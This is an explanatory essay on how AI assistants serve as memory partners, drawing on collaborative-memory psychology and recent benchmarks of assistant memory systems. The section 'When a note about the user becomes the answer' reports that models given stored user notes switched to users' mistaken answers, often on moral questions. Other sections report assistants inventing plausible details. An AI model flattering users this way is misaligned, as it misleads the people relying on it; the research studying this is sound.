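# Relying on AI assistants to remember: what research on collaborative memory implies

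## What does it mean to share remembering with a person or a machine?

In psychology, memory covers taking in information, keeping it and retrieving it later. People have never done all of this in their own heads. They keep diaries, leave notes on the fridge and ask a spouse what the plumber said. Many now also ask an AI assistant, a conversational system such as ChatGPT or Claude that a person uses to store, retrieve or reconstruct information. Psychologists have studied remembering with other people, and with outside records, since the 1980s. Their work is a good place to look for what might go wrong when the partner is a machine, but it uses some specialized terms and should be applied to AI with caution.

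### How people recall, and how recall goes wrong

The standard account divides remembering into three stages. Encoding turns an experience into something the mind can keep, storage keeps it, and retrieval brings it back. A failure at any stage looks much the same to an observer. Someone who was not listening when a name was mentioned and someone who has it on the tip of the tongue are both unable to recall it.

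Experimenters mostly test retrieval through free recall or recognition. In free recall, people study some material, often a list of words, and later produce as much of it as they can in any order. In recognition, they look at items and judge which ones they studied. Recognition is usually easier because the candidate answer is already in view. A user who reads an assistant's answer about a past event is doing something closer to recognition than to recall, since they only have to judge whether the answer looks right.

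The result can also be scored in two ways, which *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (Finley, 2025) traces to two views of what memory is. If memory is a storehouse, the natural measure is completeness, or how much of what went in came back. If memory is a representation of the past, the natural measure is accuracy, or how much of what came back really happened. Three correct lines about a two-hour meeting are accurate but very incomplete.

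Most psychologists think it is misleading to take the storehouse picture of memory literally. Since Frederic Bartlett's work in the 1930s, they have treated recall as reconstruction, in which a person builds an account from fragments of the event, general knowledge and whatever the present situation suggests. In one well-known demonstration, people who study a list of related words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" often remember "sleep", which was not on the list. In another, experimenters lead adults to remember getting lost in a shopping mall as children, which never happened. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* examines the philosopher Sarah Robins's distinction between these two kinds of error. She calls the first misremembering, because it depends on having retained something of the real event, and the second confabulation, because it does not. Such errors can occur even when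 memory is working properly. *Defending the narrative self* recounts that Bartlett and later Daniel Schacter saw them as side effects of a useful process that interprets and updates the past to suit present needs.

To see how the errors differ, suppose a user asks an assistant what the team agreed at a meeting three weeks ago. At that meeting, Owen promised to get a new quote from the printer. Nadia suggested moving the launch to May, but the team changed the subject before deciding.

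An omission error leaves out something that happened or that someone learned. The assistant would make one if its answer skipped Owen's promise. A commission error reports something that did not happen, such as the team agreeing to launch in May. A misattribution error attaches a real detail to the wrong source. The answer might attribute Owen's promise to Nadia, or present something Owen wrote in an email a week later as a decision made at the meeting. Schacter counts misattribution as a commission error, and *Time in mind* points out how much it matters for separating what happened at the time from what a person learned afterwards. It deserves separate treatment here because an answer with entirely correct content can still send the user to the wrong colleague.

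Whether an error counts as an omission or a commission depends partly on who is scoring. *Memory and False Memory for Information That Is Either Expected or Unexpected*, a study of how people recall a story, divided the story into 58 small units of meaning and scored altered units as distortions, a category between omission and commission. With only two categories, scorers have to call an altered detail one or the other. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes an AI system that wrote up simulated medication interviews. When the system recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies, the researchers classed the error as a commission, although a reader could equally call it an omission.

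A false memory is a commission error that a person sincerely takes for a memory. If an assistant reports an agreement to launch in May that nobody made, it has made a commission error. The user has a false memory only if they come to "remember" the agreement.

### Three ways an assistant can answer

An assistant may produce its answer about the meeting in quite different ways, and neither the chat window nor the wording necessarily shows which one it used.

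The assistant may answer from what its language model learned in training. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe this as implicit memory in *HaluMem*, a test of assistants' memory systems. The knowledge is spread through the model's parameters, where nobody can open, correct or delete a single entry. A private meeting was never in the training data, so the assistant should say it does not know. Any specific answer is a guess based on what meetings of that kind tend to decide. It resembles Robins's confabulation, since nothing of the actual event went into it. If the question is about a public fact, such as a tax rule the team discussed, the model may well have learned it, but the rule may have changed since, or the assistant may be unable to tell where it learned it. A notebook with no entry for that day is visibly blank. A friend who was at the meeting may also guess, but can base the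 guess on having been there.

An assistant can also draw on what the user stored or said earlier. Many assistants keep a memory across conversations, and a common design is much like the textbook stages of memory. After a conversation, a language model extracts short statements, such as "Owen is getting a quote". The system saves these statements and revises them as newer ones arrive. When the user asks a question, the system searches for relevant entries and passes them to the model that writes the answer. Other systems keep whole conversations and search those.

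Each step can go wrong. Extraction misses facts, and it misses more as conversations get longer. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) found that two such systems, Mem0 and MemU, wrote fewer and less informative entries when sessions were joined together. The paper argues that facts in the middle of a long session, or surrounded by unrelated talk, are the most likely to be lost. Chen and colleagues measured the loss with 20 simulated users. Mem0 captured 43% of the facts it should have saved from the ordinary conversations, but only 3% after the researchers padded those conversations with irrelevant exchanges. No system they tested answered as many as 70% of the questions correctly. The best was MemOS, which comes from the company where several of the researchers work.

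Commission errors enter at the same step, and one kind fits the meeting almost exactly. Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari (2026), in *AgentMemGate*, call it speculation contamination, as when a user mentions perhaps moving to Seattle and the assistant records Seattle as the user's home. They ran two commercial memory products, Mem0 and Graphiti, through 147 conversations and questioned them while the plans were still open. Of the plans that never came true, Mem0 stated 35.2% as current fact and Graphiti 27.3%. Mem0 still answered 78.9% of the final questions correctly, so a test given only at the end would have missed most of the problem. The conversations involved personal plans rather than meetings, but Nadia's suggestion has the same form and may still be open three weeks later. The error looks fixable, because when Sharma and colleagues added a step to their own system that held plans back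 until the user confirmed them, the rate on the same conversations fell to between 3.4% and 5.7%.

AI assistants can also misattribute what they remember. Chen and colleagues planted false remarks in the assistant's side of the dialogue, which the simulated user neither confirmed nor denied. In the shorter conversations, the five systems they could check ignored between 45% and 81% of these remarks and saved the rest as if they were facts about the user. An assistant could therefore suggest a May launch and later report it as the user's own plan.

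An entry can also be true when the system saves it and become false later. *STALE* (2026) is a set of 400 test scenarios in which a later event makes an older memory invalid without anyone saying so. If Owen has left the company, the note that Owen is getting the quote is wrong, even though no one retracted it. Updating entries can also introduce errors. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemTrace* that a system can store a preference correctly, overwrite it by mistake, and show no sign of trouble until a question much later. Paper notes also go out of date, but they aren't rewritten between readings.

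The assistant may also summarise a recording, transcript or document. Here a full record of the event exists, which is an advantage, and most errors come from transcribing and compressing it. Summaries are meant to leave some things out. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators checked 192 summaries of conversations and found that 29.7% skipped at least one turn entirely, most often from the middle. The paper's list of errors also includes questions reported as statements and words attributed to the wrong speaker. About 70% of the summaries contained at least one error that added or altered something. The model that wrote them, Llama 3.3, is well behind current ones, so the types of error are more informative than the rates.

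Newer systems still struggle to identify who is to do what. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the notetaking company Otter.ai, tested two systems on 238 synthetic meetings. Working from the audio alone, the system built on OpenAI's models scored 0.485 out of 1 for assigning tasks to the right person, and the one built on Google's Gemini scored 0.069. The gap between these scores means little, because only the first gives credit for partly correct names. With workplace records such as emails, slides, lists of names and voice samples, the scores rose to 0.690 and 0.630. Giving an assistant its own notes from earlier meetings did little to correct its mistakes. In one case, the system first assigned a task to "Bevan", who did not exist, and with its earlier notes it changed the name to "Devin", who was also fictitious. It identified the real person, Devon Ashby,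 only when it had the workplace records.

Evidence from real conversations comes mainly from medicine. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a 2024 pilot in which physicians checked 356 AI-written notes of their own consultations. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, invented content in 11.5%, and real remarks that did not belong in the note or were attributed to the wrong speaker in 9.3%. One note gave the patient an anxiety medicine that the patient's spouse was taking. The AI scribe for medication interviews instead made more commissions than omissions (36 and 10 among 2,160 items). These results conflict less than they seem to, because the interviews had a fixed set of items to fill in, whereas the physicians counted as an omission anything they would have put in the note themselves. The physicians checked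 the notes against their own memories, usually within a day and without a transcript, so the figures exclude anything that both they and the system missed.

A notebook and a friend can both serve as external stores, records outside the head that a person expects to consult later. Finley divides such memory into social, held by other people, and technological, held in paper or computers. An assistant is technological by this test, but it replies in sentences, as a friend does. In *Homo Promptus*, Linden, Hachem and Kondyli (2025) distinguish generative tools from older ones by the work a person hands over. Archives and videos take over storage and exact retrieval, while generative tools also take over synthesis. A notebook gives back the user's own words, and the user has to work out what they meant. An assistant also interprets them, so some of the reconstruction that used to happen in the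 user's head now happens before the user sees anything.

The friend also reconstructs the meeting, but from their own experience of it. They can forget Owen's promise, or come to believe that everyone agreed on May because it seemed sensible. Even so, they are a second witness, which an assistant working from the user's own notes is not, however fluently it agrees with the user. An assistant working from a recording has better evidence than either the user or the friend, provided the summary is faithful.

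### Three research traditions and the problem of transfer

Researchers who study transactive memory look at how people who live or work together divide up what they remember and keep track of who knows what. Daniel Wegner proposed the idea, and *Collaborative Wayfinding* gives intimate couples and teams at work as typical cases. Such a group is called a transactive memory system. For example, a team member who is asked about a meeting might not know the answer but would know that their colleague Nadia always writes things down.

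Research on collaborative recall examines how remembering together affects how much people recall and how accurately. *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring* describes the usual experiment, in which people study something such as a list of words and then recall it alone or as a group. Comparing a group with one individual would be unfair, so researchers compare it with a nominal group, which is the same number of people who recall separately and whose answers the researchers pool, counting repeats once (Guynn, 2024, *Empirical factors affecting memory in collaborative versus nominal groups*). When the collaborating group recalls less than the nominal group, the shortfall is called collaborative inhibition.

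Cognitive offloading is the use of an outside aid to reduce the mental work of a task. Researchers study when people choose to offload, whether they choose well, and what happens to the information they offload. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* gives diary entries and phone reminders as standard examples. The aid can also be a person. Armitage and Redshaw (2024) note in *Can you help me?* that people outsourced thinking to one another long before they had devices for it.

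Almost none of these experiments included an assistant. Most used word lists, human partners or plain text files, which differ from an assistant in ways that could change the result. A word list has no speakers or decisions, so researchers can use it to show that people lose or add items, but can learn little from it about how "proposed" turns into "agreed". A human partner in the laboratory has usually studied the same material as everyone else and forgets some of it, while an assistant may have a record that the user never saw. A text file returns exactly what the user typed, unless an experimenter has tampered with it. Wilson, Goodge and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *What Role(s) Will GenAI Play in Human Memory?* that researchers have applied the relevant theories mainly to the early internet (web pages, search engines and calendars), and that there is still little experimental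 work on AI.

The technical evaluations have the opposite gap. They measure how often an assistant stores or reports something wrong, but *HaluMem* simulates its users and *OSynth* uses synthetic meetings, so neither can show whether a real person would notice an error or, a month later, remember it as something that happened. Findings about human partners or text files are best read as predictions about assistants, and how good those predictions are depends on why the original effect occurs. If a partner's words disturb recall simply because they arrive at the wrong moment, text on a screen might well do the same, but an effect that depends on knowing the partner was in the room may not occur with an assistant at all.

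## Can an AI assistant be a partner in a transactive memory system?

Who the partner is matters more in research on transactive memory than in the other two traditions. People can divide up remembering only if each knows roughly what the other knows, which couples and colleagues usually learn by dealing with one another for months or years. An assistant can hold information for a user, but whether that makes it a partner in Wegner's sense depends on how much a transactive memory system requires of both sides.

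### How the theory works

Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel introduced the theory of transactive memory in a 1985 chapter on close relationships, and Wegner (1987), in *Transactive Memory*, presented it as a modern analysis of the old idea of a group mind. The theory starts with how individuals remember. Someone who puts a warranty in a drawer usually remembers the drawer and forgets the terms. Psychologists use the term metamemory for knowing what one does and does not remember, and where else to find it. In a transactive memory system, a person relies on someone else to hold the information. Wegner's example in Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function* was a husband who relies on his wife to remember a relative's birthday.

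Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, compared a transactive memory system to a group of computers with separate memories. To share information, each computer needs a directory, which is a short, up-to-date record of what the others hold. When people meet a stranger, they start their directory with stereotypes about age or sex. Partners may then agree on who looks after what, so that whoever pays the bills becomes the source for anything financial. They also pick up hints from conversation (someone who loves the zoo probably knows about animals) and notice who had access to the information. If Owen took the call from the printer, the rest of the team will assume that he knows the price.

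Members then use the directory to decide who should hold new information, a step that Wegner later called information allocation. When an email about paper sizes arrives, someone forwards it to Owen, and everyone else can forget it. Often nobody discusses this arrangement. A colleague who later needs the paper size asks Owen. Each member gains access to far more than they could store, but if the directory is wrong, two people may each forget a detail because they think the other has it.

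Lewis and Herndon (2011) recount that the theory was first about intimate couples and later became a theory of how groups perform. Researchers can't observe a team's directory directly, so they look for three signs of one: specialization (members know different things), credibility (they trust what the others tell them), and coordination (they can use one another's knowledge without much prompting or duplicated effort). Kyle Lewis's 2003 questionnaire, which UC San Diego lists among the field's key measures, covers all three with 15 items. It measures how members see their team, which may differ from what the team can recall.

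### A division of labour that made couples worse

Wegner and colleagues recruited 59 student couples who had dated exclusively for at least three months. They tested some people with their partner and paired the others with a stranger of the opposite sex. Each pair studied 64 sentences without talking, expecting to be tested together. The sentences covered seven categories, including food, history and television, and each had an underlined item to remember. One, for example, was about Midori, a Japanese melon liqueur. The researchers told some pairs to split the categories between them without regard to what either person knew. After a five-minute jigsaw puzzle, everyone wrote down what they remembered, alone, and a pair scored a point for each item that either member recalled.

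Couples recalled an average of 31.40 items when left to themselves but only 23.75 when told how to divide the remembering, a drop of about a quarter. Strangers averaged 27.64 items without instructions and 30.14 with them. The difference for strangers was not significant, and the paper gives slightly different averages for them in another passage.

The harm to couples is better supported than their advantage without instructions. That advantage reached significance only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. Still, the couples seemed to have a directory. When asked separately who was the expert in each category, partners agreed on an average of 5.52 of the seven categories, compared with 4.04 for strangers.

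The reason the instruction hurt recall is less clear. Each partner remembered less, but the overlap between their lists did not grow, so they were not wasting effort by memorising the same items. They also did as well as anyone on the jigsaw, so the instruction did not distract them generally. The losses were clearest for items that fell within a person's own expertise and that the experimenter had also assigned to them, as if pointing out a habit had disrupted it. This last finding comes from an unplanned analysis of 21 pairs, and Wegner and colleagues treat it as preliminary.

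The couples never recalled anything together, so the experiment shows how a partnership changes what people take in, but not what talking adds later. It suggests that if a company gives a meeting assistant to a team that has always relied on Nadia's notes, the team may lose some of what Nadia would have recorded until it learns to use the new arrangement. But no one in the experiment worked with a machine, and the harm may depend on a kind of familiarity that colleagues lack.

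### A one-sided partnership

Users do build directory entries for AI. For *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 knowledge workers, 11 of whom used generative AI daily or almost daily. The interviewees had clear ideas about what it was good for, such as polishing text, fixing code and answering questions they would once have typed into a search engine. They did not feel that the AI had a comparable idea of them. Colleagues knew their background and could start a conversation at the right level, while a new chat began without that background.

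The interviewees also regarded AI as knowledgeable but checked its answers anyway. In a human team, treating someone as an expert largely means not checking their answers, and one interviewee accepted whatever a supervisor said because they considered the supervisor much smarter. The interviewees were most comfortable when AI reworked material they had already vetted and least comfortable when it supplied facts that were new to them. Meske and colleagues suggest that a user's directory entry for an AI includes a "trust marker", a reminder to verify. Verifying is sensible, but it limits how much an assistant can help as a memory, because people find it hardest to check what they have forgotten.

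Coordination was also one-way. "With AI, I am the initiator," one interviewee said, and others compared the AI to an employee or a service provider. Colleagues would come to them with relevant questions, but the AI never did. From this, Meske and colleagues conclude that generative AI has no lasting metamemory, only a "temporary memory" of what the user has said in the current conversation. They based this conclusion on users' impressions and did not test the systems.

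Allocation is also lopsided. Two colleagues both have some say in who remembers a piece of information, and either may notice that neither has it. When a user mentions something to an assistant, the software either saves it or, as often happened in the tests by Chen and colleagues, fails to. Having told an assistant something is therefore a weaker reason to think it has the information than having told a colleague would be.

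Some researchers set a lower bar for partnership. Akgun and Toker, whose survey appears below, cite Hopf and colleagues, who argue that people include an intelligent system in their transactive memory once it has mastered a task well enough. That correctly describes the user's side, which is all that matters for some purposes. Someone who believes that an assistant is keeping track of their appointments may stop doing so whether or not the belief is true. But how well the pair remembers depends on what the assistant stores and whether it brings that information up when needed.

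In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) surveyed 645 college students in the United States and 246 in Türkiye, using a transactive memory scale adapted to generative AI. Students who were more practised with AI reported dividing and coordinating work with it more, and this link was stronger in the United States (0.68) than in Türkiye (0.42). Those who divided the work more were somewhat more likely to report thinking critically about the results. Students' ratings of the AI's credibility had almost no relationship with critical thinking (a correlation of 0.03).

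Specialization and coordination merged into a single factor in these answers, although Lewis's questionnaire treats them as separate. Perhaps the distinction means less when one partner gives all the instructions. Students were surveyed only once, so the results cannot establish cause and effect, and critical thinking was measured mainly by asking students whether they had thought critically. More importantly for memory, the survey measures perceptions. Every member of a human team can fill in the questionnaire, but here only the user can, so an assistant that loses half of what it is told could still score well if its users have not noticed.

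### Does persistent memory change this?

One of Meske and colleagues' interviewees complained, "As soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again." That is no longer true of the main assistants when their memory features are on. The researchers do not report when they held the interviews or which settings people used. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a list of saved notes about the user in 2024, and in April 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on past conversations more generally. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude gained similar features later that year. The term "temporary memory" still applies to chats with these features switched off and to anything the system fails to save.

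AI assistants have varied in how much of their memory users can inspect. ChatGPT's users could read its saved notes and delete them one by one, but they had no equivalent list of everything it might draw from old chats. Claude's users could read and edit a written summary. The companies advertise these features as a way for the assistant to get to know the user. Columbia Journalism Review notes that Google assures people that Gemini "understands you". But researchers have found that users control less of what gets stored than the companies promised.

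An AI assistant may not work from the same summary that its user can read. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) built a diary companion called Luke for an experiment. Users could review daily and monthly summaries before each session, but the language model received a different summary instead. Users who found no errors in the summaries they reviewed had therefore learned little about what information Luke would have.

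Persistent memory gives an assistant more to retrieve, but metamemory also requires some knowledge of what is stored. Luke sometimes failed at this. When a user asked what they had said earlier about Brittany, it replied that they had not talked about Brittany yet, although they had. A friend who forgets a conversation is more likely to say "I don't remember" than to deny that it took place.

### Whether assistants use what they store

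Sumida and colleagues gave Luke to 40 people from November 2025 to February 2026. Luke ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model. The researchers varied how much of the earlier conversations it received, from a summary alone to the summary plus every previous turn. They found 72 moments when a user had referred back to something or asked whether Luke remembered it, wrote 316 questions about the facts involved, and tested the model on those questions.

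With the full history, the model answered 78.8% of the questions correctly when asked directly, but its ordinary replies to the users' remarks mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts. One user, for example, planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended. The model could name Bruno Mars and four Japanese artists when asked directly, but it replied to the user only that it hoped the music would bring some calm.

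The model's replies showed some memory of the topic 22.2% of the time. This is a fairer measure than the 7.9% figure, which makes the problem look worse than it is because users don't want a reply that lists every artist. Sumida and colleagues sorted the 72 replies by type and found that 28 were generic, 17 contained invented details, and only two indicated that the model didn't remember. The invented details are more worrying for users because they look like successful recall.

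A newer model and dedicated memory products both did better. GPT-5.5, given only a summary, showed memory of the topic in 53.4% of its replies. The memory products Mem0 and Letta raised the older model's rate to 58.3% and 56.9%. Supplying more history hardly raised this rate for any of the three models tested, though it made their direct answers much more accurate. In a further test, the older model listed the relevant details from earlier conversations, then wrote its reply with access to that list. In 37 of the 48 cases where the list was right, it still left the details out, so the failure came in writing the reply and not from missing information.

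In Wegner's terms, the weak point is retrieval. A partner who hears "that music you told me about" will usually supply the name, whereas Luke did much better when someone asked for it. Users can get around this by asking direct questions, but only about things they remember storing, and the more completely they leave something to the assistant, the less likely they are to know to ask about it.

An assistant could help by raising the matter before the user does. Luke did so in 66 verified cases, showing more initiative than Meske and colleagues' interviewees had seen. Most of these reminders were accurate, but users took up the topic only about 30% of the time, and the few badly timed reminders came in sessions that users rated lower. One user had just had a serious fight with his wife when Luke greeted him with a question about a child's day.

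Satisfaction ratings would not have shown much of this. Users were about equally happy with Luke whether it had every earlier turn or only a summary. Memory came up in only 3.5% of sessions, so users had no chance to notice a difference in most conversations. In the 48 rated sessions where a user referred back to something, ratings were higher when Luke's reply showed that it remembered. But those sessions came from only 16 people, and something else about the good conversations could explain their higher ratings.

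### When a note about the user becomes the answer

Even a memory that an assistant does use can make it a worse source. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this for Writer, a company that develops AI for businesses. They generated conversations in which a simulated user held a mistaken view about a scientific, medical or moral question, and then put that question to a model. The model saw either the question alone, the question after the full conversation, or the question with notes that a commercial memory product had extracted from it. Their main measure was sycophancy, meaning here the share of questions that the model got right without any history but then switched to the user's wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

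| What the model saw | Science and medicine: correct | Science and medicine: switched to user's error | Moral questions: correct | Moral questions: switched to user's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 87.9% | 1.3% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 87.9% | 1.1% | 89.7% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 85.7% | 3.5% | 55.7% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 86.3% | 2.6% | 62.3% | 34.3% |
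| Notes from Zep | 85.7% | 3.7% | 78.6% | 18.1% |

Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points in science and medicine. It fell severely on moral questions, where the model with Mem0's notes did little better than guessing between the two options. "Correct" is a looser term for moral questions, because the right answers came from stories whose moral norms crowd workers broadly agreed on. But the model had chosen those answers itself before it saw the notes.

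Bensal and colleagues trace most of the effect to extraction, because memory systems tend to save what the user said and drop the assistant's objections. When the researchers had the assistant argue with the user instead of supporting them, the rate on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's side, but hardly changed with Mem0. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. A user who changes their mind would therefore benefit from saying so before closing the chat.

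A note about what the user believes is, in effect, a directory entry about the user. A good colleague who knew that Owen was wrong about the tax rules would take care to correct him. In these tests, the model sometimes adopted the user's mistake instead, rarely in science and medicine but often on moral questions. The pair then loses the main benefit of specialization, which is that the partner knows something the user does not. The notes also often corrected the model when it was wrong and the simulated user was right.

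The rates probably do not carry over to everyday use. The conversations were synthetic, and each stored misconception concerned the question that came next. The products were also add-ons that developers buy, and the memory built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini may behave differently. However, there is some supporting evidence from real users. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study of people's extended conversations with language models. Stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree with them or mirror their views, according to Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*.

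The effect also seems avoidable. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate test of factual recall rose slightly. They do not recommend the summaries as they stand, because nothing updates them and contradictions would pile up. They also tried feeding the assistant's remarks into Mem0 as though the user had made them. This halved the rate of sycophancy, but the resulting notes typically credited the user with the assistant's corrections.

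## What do people still remember after handing information to an assistant?

Users still remember some of the information they give an assistant. That memory matters most when the assistant's notes are incomplete or wrong, because the user may have nothing else to check them against. Experiments with notebooks and computer files suggest that people remember less of what they expect to look up later. The evidence on AI is newer and more mixed, partly because most of it concerns people who used an assistant to learn something rather than to store information.

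### The Google effect and its replications

Much of this work starts from *Google effects on memory* (2011), in which Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported four experiments. People who expected to have access to information later recalled less of it but were better at recalling where to find it (the "directory entry" in Wegner's earlier theory). In one experiment, people who thought a computer had erased their information recalled more of it than people who thought the computer had saved it. Psychologists call this the Google effect, although it concerns saved files as much as search engines.

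The paper also reported that hard questions make people think of computers. Participants answered 16 easy or 16 hard trivia questions, then named the colours of words on a screen while holding a six-digit number in mind. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colour of words like "Google" and "browser", as if those words were already on their minds and distracted them from the colour.

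That result did not replicate when Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment as one of 21 in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. With 234 participants, they found no reliable slowing (p = 0.45, according to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications). Sparrow objected afterwards that the replication differed from the original. For instance, her participants had memorised a new number before every word, while the replication used one number for a whole block of words. Camerer and colleagues thought it implausible that this explained the failure but could not rule it out.

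A team in Berlin then redesigned the experiment to meet these objections, as reported in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*. They gave participants a new number for each word and replaced dated terms such as "Netscape" with "WhatsApp" and "Chrome". They tested 117 people and analysed the 89 who were no older than 44. The results were five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. The team had not planned to leave out the older participants, but including them strengthened the case against the effect. Most of those who answered a final question (57 of 78) said they would normally look up a hard trivia question online, even though this habit didn't show up in how fast people named colours.

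Neither replication tested whether people forget what they save. Camerer and colleagues replicated the first experiment with a significant result in each paper, which here was the colour-naming one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites the failed replication when declining to count the recall finding as evidence, but that finding needs its own replications.

Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, again found that people remembered less of what they had saved, but only when a practice round had first shown them that saving worked. They found no evidence of the effect without the practice round. The effect may sometimes be hard to reproduce because people in a laboratory have little reason to trust an unfamiliar program.

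If trust is what matters, a user could forget just as much when the assistant fails to save what they told it. The memory products that Chen and colleagues tested often failed to save what users told them.

### Why people take in less

The simplest explanation for the effect is that people don't try as hard to remember. Repeating a word under one's breath or building a story around it takes effort, and people have little reason to do it if a complete list will be available later. Kelly and Risko (2022), in *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*, call this the study-effort hypothesis. They tested it in two online experiments with 200 people in total.

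Participants studied four lists of 20 words, typing out each word and moving to the next when they were ready. During the tests on the first three lists, they could see what they had typed, and they recalled about 97% of the words. This taught them to rely on the typed list. On the fourth test, they could not see what they had typed. Half of the participants knew this before they started studying the fourth list, and the other half found out at the test.

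When people expected to have the list, it affected how long they studied and whether they used a memory strategy. These changes explained part of the drop in recall, but much of it remained after Kelly and Risko controlled for both. Time on a screen and a yes-or-no question about strategies are crude measures, so they may have missed differences in how hard people concentrated. Losing the list at the last moment may also have disrupted people's recall. Kelly and Risko replaced participants who recalled less than 80% of the words while their lists were in view, so the results apply to people who do rely on such a list.

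Which words people forget also suggests a lack of effort. In ordinary free recall, people best remember the first few words, which they have had the most chance to rehearse, and the last few, which are still fresh. In earlier experiments by Kelly and Risko at the University of Waterloo, relying on a list often reduced recall of the first words more than recall of the last.

In a later Waterloo experiment, 192 people wrote their lists on paper. Those who expected to have their list at the test recalled 30% of the words, while those who knew they would not have it recalled 54%. The gap was again larger for the first words than for the middle ones, but this difference was only just statistically significant, and a different analysis of the same data found no significant difference. The experimenters also printed one word in large red letters for half of the participants. Those participants remembered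 that word better than the others whether or not they expected to have their list, presumably because noticing it takes no deliberate effort.

If the same holds for a meeting where an assistant takes the notes, people would still remember two colleagues losing their tempers. They would be more likely to forget Owen's promise to get a quote from the printer, which nobody had any reason to dwell on. This prediction comes from studies that used paper and text files. Unlike people studying a word list, people in a meeting also talk, argue and take on tasks, so Owen might well remember his own promise.

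### Fewer true memories and more false ones

Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, found that taking in less can make people less accurate as well as more forgetful. In three experiments, people studied and wrote down lists of words closely related to one word that was not on the list. For example, a list containing "bed", "rest" and "tired" leads people to remember "sleep". The researchers compared people's recall when they expected to have their written lists at the test with their recall when they knew they would not.

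People who expected to have access to their lists recalled fewer of the words they had studied and more related words that they had not studied. Relying on the lists therefore increased both omission and commission errors, even though the lists were correct.

Lu and colleagues explain this by distinguishing verbatim from gist memory. Verbatim memory preserves particular items, such as having seen the word "tired", while gist memory preserves the general meaning, such as the list having been about sleep. People pick up the gist almost automatically as they read, but verbatim memory benefits more from deliberate study. Someone who relies on a written list skips much of that study, so they remember the gist fairly well but the actual words poorly.

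At the test, the gist brings "sleep" to mind. People who remember the exact words on the list can often reject it because it wasn't among them, but people who remember only the gist can't make that check. Other results from the same laboratory fit this account, since offloading a list impairs memory for its general theme less than memory for its individual words.

Some of the false recall may be guessing. People who can remember only a few words may write down plausible ones to fill the page. We therefore can't tell from the number of false words alone how many of those words people sincerely believed they remembered.

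Either way, the finding matters for assistants because it suggests which errors users may miss. Suppose a user remembers that the team discussed the launch but not what anyone said about it. If an assistant wrongly reports that the team agreed on May, nothing the user remembers would contradict it. Language models also tend to fill gaps with plausible details, so an assistant's most likely errors may be the ones such a user is least able to reject. People often miss changes even to a plain file that they saved themselves.

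### What people gain by saving

Letting go of saved information can also help people remember new information. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had students study one file of words, then either save it or close it without saving it before studying a second file. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, the students remembered more of the second file when they had saved the first.

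The benefit disappeared when the students thought that the saved file might not be there later. According to Scientific American, it also disappeared when the first file held only two words instead of the usual eight. Both exceptions make sense if saving helps by getting old material out of the way. Two words are not much of a distraction, and students who might lose the file had reason to keep its words in mind.

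Another team replicated these results in *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021). They found the same benefit for learned movements, and evidence that people encode new material better after saving the old. In one of their three experiments, people also remembered the saved words less well. This suggests that the Google effect and the benefit Storm and Stone found may both result from saving. Whether saving is worthwhile depends on which material the person will later need to remember without help.

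This could be a good exchange for someone with two meetings in a row, since handing the notes from the first to an assistant might make the second easier to follow. But unlike a closed file, a chat assistant often replies with a summary and a question about what to do next. That could remind the user of the old material and undo some of the benefit. It would be simple to test whether this happens.

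### Studying with ChatGPT

The AI experiments are mostly about people who used a chatbot to learn something new. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned 120 business students at a Brazilian university to prepare a ten-minute talk on an artificial intelligence topic, with ChatGPT or without any AI. The ChatGPT group used GPT-4 with the memory feature off. The others used textbooks, lecture notes, library databases and ordinary web search. About 45 days later, the students took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions.

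Students who had used ChatGPT answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for the others. The gap was 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for a study method. ChatGPT users also reported studying less, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8.

The ChatGPT group's shorter study time could explain part of the gap. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the difference fell from 11 percentage points to 6.5 but remained significant. Barcaui takes this as evidence that ChatGPT did harm beyond reducing study time. The evidence is weak because the students estimated their own study times, and the two groups' times overlapped so little that few students in one group could be matched with someone in the other who had studied for a similar time. The paper also seems to contain an error, since it gives a t-statistic of 4.92 for the difference in study time, but the averages and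 standard deviations printed with it imply about 11.

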